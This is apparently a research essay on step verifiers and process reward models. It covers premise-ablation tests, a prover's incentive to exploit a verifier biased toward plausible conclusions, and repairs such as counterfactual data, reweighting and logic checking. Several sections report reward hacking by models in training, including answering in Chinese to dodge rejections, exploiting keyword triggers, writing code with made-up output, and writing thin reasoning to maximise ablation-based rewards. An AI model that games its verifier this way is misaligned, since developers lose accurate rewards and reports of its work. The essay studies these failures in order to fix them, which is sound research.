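The placements are approximate, and real verifiers mix these behaviors. GPT-3.5, for example, still rejected most of the swapped items whose conclusions it judged true. Curie is the clearest case because it accepted nearly everything.

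Deleting the premises is not enough to distinguish a verifier that reads them from one that matches words, because both reject the step. Verifiers that score plausibility, look for contradictions or accept everything all accept it, so deletion can't distinguish those three either. A random swap gives the same verdict as deletion in every row, so running both tests doesn't help distinguish these five types. Swaps are still useful in practice because they avoid the odd behavior that an empty premise field can cause.

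The contradicting edit groups the verifiers differently, putting the premise reader with the contradiction seeker and the other three together. Combined with deletion, it identifies every type except the plausibility scorer and the verifier that accepts everything, which still give identical results. A conclusion that nobody believes, such as "armor conducts water", separates these two because only the verifier that accepts everything will accept it.

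The unsupporting edit is the only change in the table that a verifier can't pass without reading the premises. The edited premises contain every word of the conclusion and contradict nothing, so a verifier that only matches words or looks for contradictions will wrongly accept the step. But a verifier that accepts the step could have any of four faults, and the other changes are needed to find out which.

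Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B is in the fourth row because its score hardly fell when the question was removed but fell sharply when the numbers were inconsistent. Tiwari and colleagues also found that it gives top scores to a solution consisting only of a sentence that announces a step-by-step solution. A contradiction seeker checks only for errors, and that sentence contains none.

These results don't settle whether the reward models read the question properly. If solutions restate their questions, a scorer that does so will also show a small fall in score after deletion and a large one after the numbers change. The swap would distinguish the two kinds of scorer, since one that reads the question properly should reject it, but the paper contradicts itself on that result. The one-sentence solution is also inconclusive, because it makes no inference that a judge of validity could fault.

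The Llama scorers fit that row less well. Swapping the questions eliminated the benefit of selection, so these scorers clearly react to a question that doesn't belong to the solution. They may be reading the question or only matching its topic. Xu and colleagues report no best-of-N results with changed numbers, which could have helped distinguish these possibilities.

All the number changes in these studies are contradicting edits. For example, the altered question puts Jeff's work 8 miles away, while the solution puts it 3 miles away. An unsupporting edit would be just as easy to make by changing "3 miles away" to "a few miles away" in the question and leaving the solution as it is. The question would then not contradict the solution, but it would not justify the 3 miles either. A scorer that reads the question should lower its score, while one that only looks for contradictions should not.

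## What a prover can gain, and how verifiers are repaired

If nobody trains on a verifier's scores, a bias toward believable conclusions makes it accept a fairly steady share of bad steps. Training a prover on those scores is riskier because it changes the mix of steps the prover sends to the verifier.

### The prover's incentive

Take an invented verifier that accepts 90% of valid steps, 55% of invalid steps with plausible conclusions and 10% of other invalid steps. At first, 70% of the prover's steps are valid, 10% are invalid but plausible, and 20% are invalid in other ways. The share of steps that the verifier accepts is

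$$0.70 \times 0.90 + 0.10 \times 0.55 + 0.20 \times 0.10 = 0.705$$

The table compares this starting point with two ways in which the prover could change.

| The prover | Valid | Invalid, plausible | Invalid, other | Accepted | Invalid share of accepted steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 10% | 20% | 70.5% | 10.6% |
| Makes all its invalid steps plausible | 70% | 30% | 0% | 79.5% | 20.8% |
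| Makes some of its invalid steps valid | 81.25% | 10% | 8.75% | 79.5% | 8.0% |

If the prover makes every invalid step plausible, acceptance rises by nine points and the invalid share of accepted steps almost doubles, although the prover writes no more valid steps than before. The prover could also gain nine points by turning a little over half of its implausible invalid steps into valid ones. A developer who watches only the acceptance rate can't tell which of these happened.

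The verifier still accepts valid steps most often. An implausible invalid step has a 10% chance of acceptance, which rises to 90% if the prover makes it valid and to 55% if the prover only makes it plausible. Which change the prover makes therefore depends largely on which is easier to learn. Finding premises that support a conclusion may take knowledge the prover lacks, while it already learned to write believable sentences in pretraining. Once an invalid step is plausible, making it valid adds only 35 points, compared with 80 for an implausible step, so the incentive to repair it is less than half as strong.

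The verifier's error rate also rises, even though the verifier is fixed. It accepts 25% of the invalid steps at the start and 55% once they are all plausible. An error rate that a developer measures before training can therefore be far too low by the end.

All this assumes that the prover has some choice of conclusion, as it does when it writes the intermediate steps of a tree. If the task fixes the conclusion, the prover can't substitute a more plausible one. But a verifier that scored only the conclusion's plausibility would then give every set of premises the same reward, so the reward would not favor good premises over bad ones.

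### Training against verifiers with planted errors

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two language models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, to add long decimal numbers. A program can check these answers exactly, so the researchers could introduce errors into a perfect verifier and still track the models' true accuracy.

A verifier's errors can be random or systematic. A random error depends only on whether the answer is right, as when the verifier flips a fixed share of its verdicts. A systematic error depends on some feature of the question or answer, so the model may learn to trigger or avoid the error.

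Random errors mostly slowed training and had little effect on the final accuracy. Systematic rejections of correct answers had much the same effect. When the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

Verifiers that systematically accepted wrong answers did more damage. In one experiment, the verifier accepted answers that were close to correct. By about the 50th training step it accepted nearly every wrong answer, so right and wrong answers earned the same reward and learning stalled. In other experiments, the verifier accepted any answer that contained a certain keyword. When the keyword was a polite opening word, the model learned to use it and its accuracy levelled off too low. When the keyword was a word associated with programming, the model began to write code with made-up output instead of doing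 the sums, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a quantity they call conditional advantage:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of answers with feature $t$, and $A^*(y)$ measures how much better answer $y$ is than the model's other answers to the same question, as judged by the perfect verifier. A positive value means answers with the feature tend to be better than average. Rewarding a common feature caused collapse if its value was negative and a plateau if its value was positive. Rare features with a negative value usually died out.

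A plausible conclusion is a common feature and probably has positive value, since valid steps from true premises have true conclusions. If the arithmetic results carry over, a prover trained on a plausibility-biased verifier would improve for a while and then stop improving, even as its acceptance rate kept rising. This is an extrapolation, because keywords and near misses in arithmetic are very different from believable sentences.

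The experiments also show that a verifier's initial error rate predicts little about how the models turn out. When Egashira and colleagues made the verifier accept near misses on only one side of the correct answer, it made strictly fewer errors than before, yet the models ended up worse, probably because they had learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

### Evidence from ordinary verifiers

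Errors in real verifiers have had mixed effects. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of automatic rewards and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their number. An error does the most harm when the model in training can find and reproduce it.

The clearest case of drift comes from a study in which a language model graded medical answers against a list of criteria. Among the criteria newly credited by a weak grader, the share that the answers didn't meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. This resembles the invented example, where most of the extra acceptances are undeserved. There was no such trend with a stronger grader.

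Process reward models are closer to step verifiers, and the evidence on them is also worrying. In one study in the review, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 71% to 31% after training on such scores. In another, 43% of the reward a model had gained in training disappeared when the researchers rephrased its solutions. That part of the reward was for wording, which differs from plausibility but is just as irrelevant to whether a step is valid.

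Drift doesn't always follow, though. One study trained a model on programming problems whose tests let some wrong programs through. The training reward rose by 8.37 points more than it should have, but accuracy on new problems hardly changed, and the share of programs wrongly accepted did not grow over 800 training steps. The model apparently never learned to exploit the gaps in the tests. I expect a plausibility bias to be easier to exploit, because a believable conclusion helps with every step, while the gaps in a test suite differ from problem to problem.

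None of these experiments trained a prover against an entailment step verifier and then had people check the accepted steps. The wider evidence is also limited, because 44 of the 46 reviewed studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

### Can training tolerate wrong rewards?

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) seems to point the other way. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions, using various language models as verifiers. Three frontier models then scored the trained models' answers. On average, training with Gemma 4 26B as the verifier gave 95% of the improvement from the best verifier, at about 1% of the frontier models' grading cost.

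The errors in this study are mistakes the verifiers made on their own. Many are probably systematic rather than random, because a language model's mistakes usually depend on what it reads, but the researchers did not sort them or test for biases that a model could exploit. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, randomly flipping up to 20% of the verdicts on computer programs lowered the reward by only about a point.

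Some results support the view that the kind of error matters. On the harder medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B agreed with the frontier models about equally well, each with an F1 of about 0.76. Training with Gemma gave one of the best results, but the 8-billion-parameter model trained on verdicts from Qwen3 8B, a model in its own family, ended up worse than before training. The agreement rate did not predict this failure, and Plesner and colleagues don't explain it.

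Scoring by frontier models could also hide a weakness they share with the training verifier. If both favor confident, believable answers, a model that learns to write them will score higher with both. Two people checked 50 of one frontier model's verdicts and found no errors, but the sample is too small to rule this out. The study gives good reason not to pay for the most accurate verifier available, but it is not evidence that a verifier with a plausibility bias is safe to train on.

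### Invalid steps made from valid ones

The most direct repair is to change the training data so that the conclusion alone no longer predicts the label. Yang and colleagues made invalid steps from valid ones by removing some of the premises or replacing one with a similarly worded fact, while leaving the conclusion unchanged. The same conclusion therefore appears under both labels, and a model that sees only the conclusion cannot tell the valid step from the invalid one.

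The method needs no human labelling, but it can introduce new shortcuts. A step with one of its two premises removed is unusually short, so the verifier could learn to reject single-premise steps without reading them. Replacing the premise instead of deleting it avoids that clue, and choosing similarly worded facts makes it harder to rely on shared words. Yang and colleagues also created examples labelled invalid by copying a premise as the conclusion. Such steps are valid but useless, so these examples teach the verifier to judge something other than validity.

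People checked 100 steps from each version and found 77% valid with the verifier and search, and 65% without them. The 12-point difference is encouraging, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 25 points. On EntailmentBank, dropping the verifier's score from the search lowered the share of fully correct proofs from 33.3% to 31.9%, a drop about as large as the variation between training runs. The verifier mattered much more on RuleTaker, a collection of simple artificial sentences, where proof accuracy fell from 99.2% to 91.4% without it.

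These figures measure the whole system. Yang and colleagues did not test the finished verifier by changing its premises, so we can't tell from these figures how well it learned to read them.

### Stricter labels for a small classifier

Weir and colleagues improved the labels instead. They had GPT-4 apply their detailed scoring rules to about 24,000 steps for each of two question sets, then trained a small RoBERTa classifier on its judgments. The steps for each set covered about 2,300 conclusions, so each conclusion appeared with roughly ten different groups of premises. If the groups for one conclusion vary in quality, the classifier has to use the premises to predict the label.

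They measured the result with $F_{0.5}$, which combines precision $P$, the share of accepted steps that are valid, with recall $R$, the share of valid steps that the classifier accepts:

$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\,P R}{0.25\,P + R}$$

The formula gives precision more weight than recall. The table compares the new classifier with the best similar one already available. The last column, calculated from precision and recall, gives the number of invalid steps accepted per 100 valid steps in the test set.

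| Test set | Classifier | Precision | Recall | $F_{0.5}$ | Invalid steps accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | Existing | 42 | 68 | 45 | 94 |
| Science questions | New | 68 | 57 | 66 | 27 |
| HotpotQA | Existing | 39 | 85 | 44 | 133 |
| HotpotQA | New | 56 | 56 | 56 | 44 |
| BaRDa | Existing | 76 | 90 | 79 | 28 |
| BaRDa | New | 83 | 47 | 72 | 10 |

On the science questions, the new classifier accepts far fewer invalid steps and loses relatively few valid ones. On HotpotQA, whose questions are about obscure facts, it loses a third of the valid steps that the existing classifier accepted. On BaRDa, whose annotators used a looser standard, it rejects more than half of the valid steps and scores lower overall. Some of the improvement must therefore come from being stricter, which the $F_{0.5}$ score can't separate from better reading of the premises.

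The science labels also let a verifier keep using part of the shortcut. They depend on whether the premises are true, and in the sample that people labelled, no step towards a wrong answer counted as valid. A classifier can therefore safely reject any false conclusion in such data. But true conclusions come with both good and bad premises, and a plausibility-based verifier gets these cases wrong.

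The classifier did help in practice. Weir and colleagues added it to a proof-search system with a version of ChatGPT trained on the same kind of labels. Accuracy rose from 72.8% to 79.2% on EntailmentBank's questions and from 46.1% to 51.3% on HotpotQA. The proofs also scored higher on quality, but GPT-4 assigned those scores using the rules it had taught the classifiers, so the rise in accuracy is better evidence.

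### Training against a conclusion-only model

If a developer can't replace the data, a conclusion-only model can show which examples to trust less. Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, trained such a model on SNLI and then gave each example the weight

$$w = \frac{1}{c^{1.5}}$$

where $c$ is the conclusion-only model's confidence in its preferred label (the full formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator). An example with a confidence of 0.95 gets a weight of about 1.1, and one with a confidence of 0.4 gets about 4.0. The main model therefore learns more from examples whose conclusions give little away.

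Accuracy barely changed, from 89.3% to 89.1%, while agreement with the conclusion-only model fell from 49.9% to 45.0%. This is weak evidence of a repair, because a perfect model would agree with the conclusion-only model exactly when that model is right. Mathew gives two figures for how often it was right, 45.8% and 57.7%. The drop brings agreement closer to the perfect model's rate under the first figure but further from it under the second. The experiment also used only one small model, with 14 million parameters.

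The weighting is also flawed because it plays down every example on which the conclusion-only model is confident, even those it gets wrong. The examples it gets wrong, such as a sentence with "nobody" that does follow from its premise, are the most useful for unlearning the shortcut. A true product of experts avoids this flaw by multiplying the two models' probabilities for each label during training and correcting the main model according to the combined prediction. A confident mistake by the conclusion-only model then leads to a large correction.

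Entailer's training data has almost no invalid steps with true conclusions. Giving more weight to the few that exist is a poor substitute for writing more, because weighting can't supply examples that the data lacks.

### Counterfactual training data

Cheng and colleagues generated such examples with a program that extracted relations between verbs from news articles, for example that being assassinated in a place entails dying there. The program then filled in random names of the right type, producing pairs like "Steve Jobs was assassinated in London" and "Steve Jobs died in London". The second sentence follows from the first, but both are false, so remembering facts about Jobs doesn't help. The training set had 5,500 valid and 5,500 invalid pairs.

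Training on them reduced attestation bias in all four models. On the random-predicate swap, the bias fell from 23.1 percentage points to 6.0 for Llama-3-8B and from 19.2 to 8.3 for Llama-3-70B. Both reductions were larger than those from step-by-step reasoning. The models also got better at judging unaltered pairs, which is evidence that they had not simply become stricter.

However, the test closely resembled the training. In both, a single predicate connects two names, and the invalid pairs come from replacing a predicate. The result doesn't show how the models would handle a step with several premises, where the error may be in how the premises are combined.

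### Translation into logic

A logical solver derives conclusions only from the premises it is given. It can't derive that armor conducts electricity from formal versions of "armor is made of metal" and "metal conducts heat", however familiar the conclusion is. *VeriCoT* uses this property to check chains of reasoning. A language model translates each step into first-order logic, and a solver called Z3 checks whether the step follows from the statements already established. If it doesn't, the language model proposes further premises from the source text or from common sense, and the solver checks again.

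The table gives the share of chains in which every step passed, and how often the final answer was correct in those chains and in all chains.

| Questions | Chains that passed | Correct when passed | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (simple artificial rules) | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| BioASQ (biomedical research) | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
| SARA (tax law) | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

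Passing the check was a strong sign of a correct answer on the artificial rules but added little on biomedical questions. These figures measure whether answers are correct, and a correct answer can still follow a bad step. The method also rejected most chains on all three sets, including many that led to correct answers.

Stating every premise makes the gaps visible, but plausibility still plays a part, because the language model could still add "metal conducts electricity" to the armor step with the premise about heat. When the system couldn't add premises, it passed only 3.3%, 2.9% and 0.6% of the chains. That version is too strict to be useful, partly because adding premises is also how the system brings in facts from the source text.

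Translation can also go wrong. Gupta and Joshi point out that in mathematics, a checker can confirm that a formal proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its writer intended.

*VeriCoT* also used its verdicts for training. The share of chains that passed rose by a relative 18%, and answer accuracy stayed the same or improved. But the same system supplied the training signal and measured the increase in the pass rate. The chains may have become more valid, or they may have come to rely on premises that the language model readily approves.

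Training could also alternate between a slow, strict checker and a faster verifier. In the arithmetic experiments, using the perfect verifier for one training step in ten was enough to overcome most of the plateaus. Preventing collapse required using it every second step, and in most cases the model kept the wrongly rewarded habit while also learning to answer correctly. How well this would work with an imperfect checker is unknown.

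### Training on the test itself

Rewarding a verifier for passing premise-ablation tests may not repair it. In *CRoS*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) show that a similar idea failed for models that write reasoning. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on puzzles and rewarded it for correct answers. In some versions, a correct answer received a larger reward if it depended on the written reasoning. They tested this by removing or reordering the steps. The table shows the effect of each extra reward.

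| Extra reward | Informative steps | Average length in tokens | Accuracy on unfamiliar puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 1,890 | 41.8% |
| The answer changes when steps are missing | 41% | 350 | 34.2% |
| The answer becomes less probable when steps are missing | 31% | 316 | 34.2% |
| The answer becomes less probable when steps are out of order | 54% | 1,762 | 46.8% |

Other researchers devised the two measures based on missing steps to check whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. When these measures were used as rewards, the models wrote short reasoning with little content, and at most 30% of it explicitly derived the answer. Yu and colleagues suggest that an answer with so little supporting reasoning is partly a guess, so almost any cut to the reasoning will change the answer. Rewarding sensitivity to planted errors had a similar side effect, reducing the share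 of responses in which the model corrected itself from 18% to 12%, presumably because a model that catches errors is less sensitive to them.

Their own reward, based on reordering, avoided these problems because it leaves the content of each step intact. But it made the model follow misleading hints more often and decline fewer unanswerable questions.

The loss of information doesn't carry over directly to a verifier. Yu and colleagues' models wrote the text that the test then altered, so they could make that text more fragile. A verifier in training receives steps it didn't write, so it can't make their premises less informative. The reordering reward doesn't carry over either, because reordering self-contained premises shouldn't change a verifier's score.

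A large score gap can still come from the wrong source. A verifier rewarded only for the gap could learn to give a low score to anything that looks altered. Qiu and colleagues' fact-checkers did something close to this when they learned to recognise a marker for missing evidence perfectly but failed on real, insufficient evidence. Likewise, a verifier that rejected every step with only one premise would pass any test that deletes one of two premises, but would still accept "armor conducts electricity" from premises about heat.

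Training on known failures can also leave similar failures unfixed. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that trained a language-model judge on meaningless responses it had wrongly accepted. In later training runs, the average number of wrong acceptances fell from 655 to 42, and they no longer caused collapses. But a new search found other meaningless responses that the repaired judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

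Developers can reduce these risks by rewarding correct verdicts instead of large gaps. The training data should then include changes that should not affect the score, such as rewording a premise or removing a redundant one, and edits that make an invalid step valid. It also helps to keep one kind of change out of training, for example by training the verifier on deletions and swaps and then testing it on counterfactual edits.

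The danger is greater if a developer rewards the prover for a larger score gap to discourage idle premises. The prover writes both the premises and the conclusion, so it is in the same position as Yu and colleagues' models. Suppose the verifier gives the armor step 0.97 with its premises and 0.60 without them, a gap of 0.37. An equally valid step towards an obscure fact might score 0.97 and 0.05, a gap of 0.92. The prover would get a larger reward for avoiding familiar conclusions, and a still larger one for adding a premise that merely restates an obscure conclusion.
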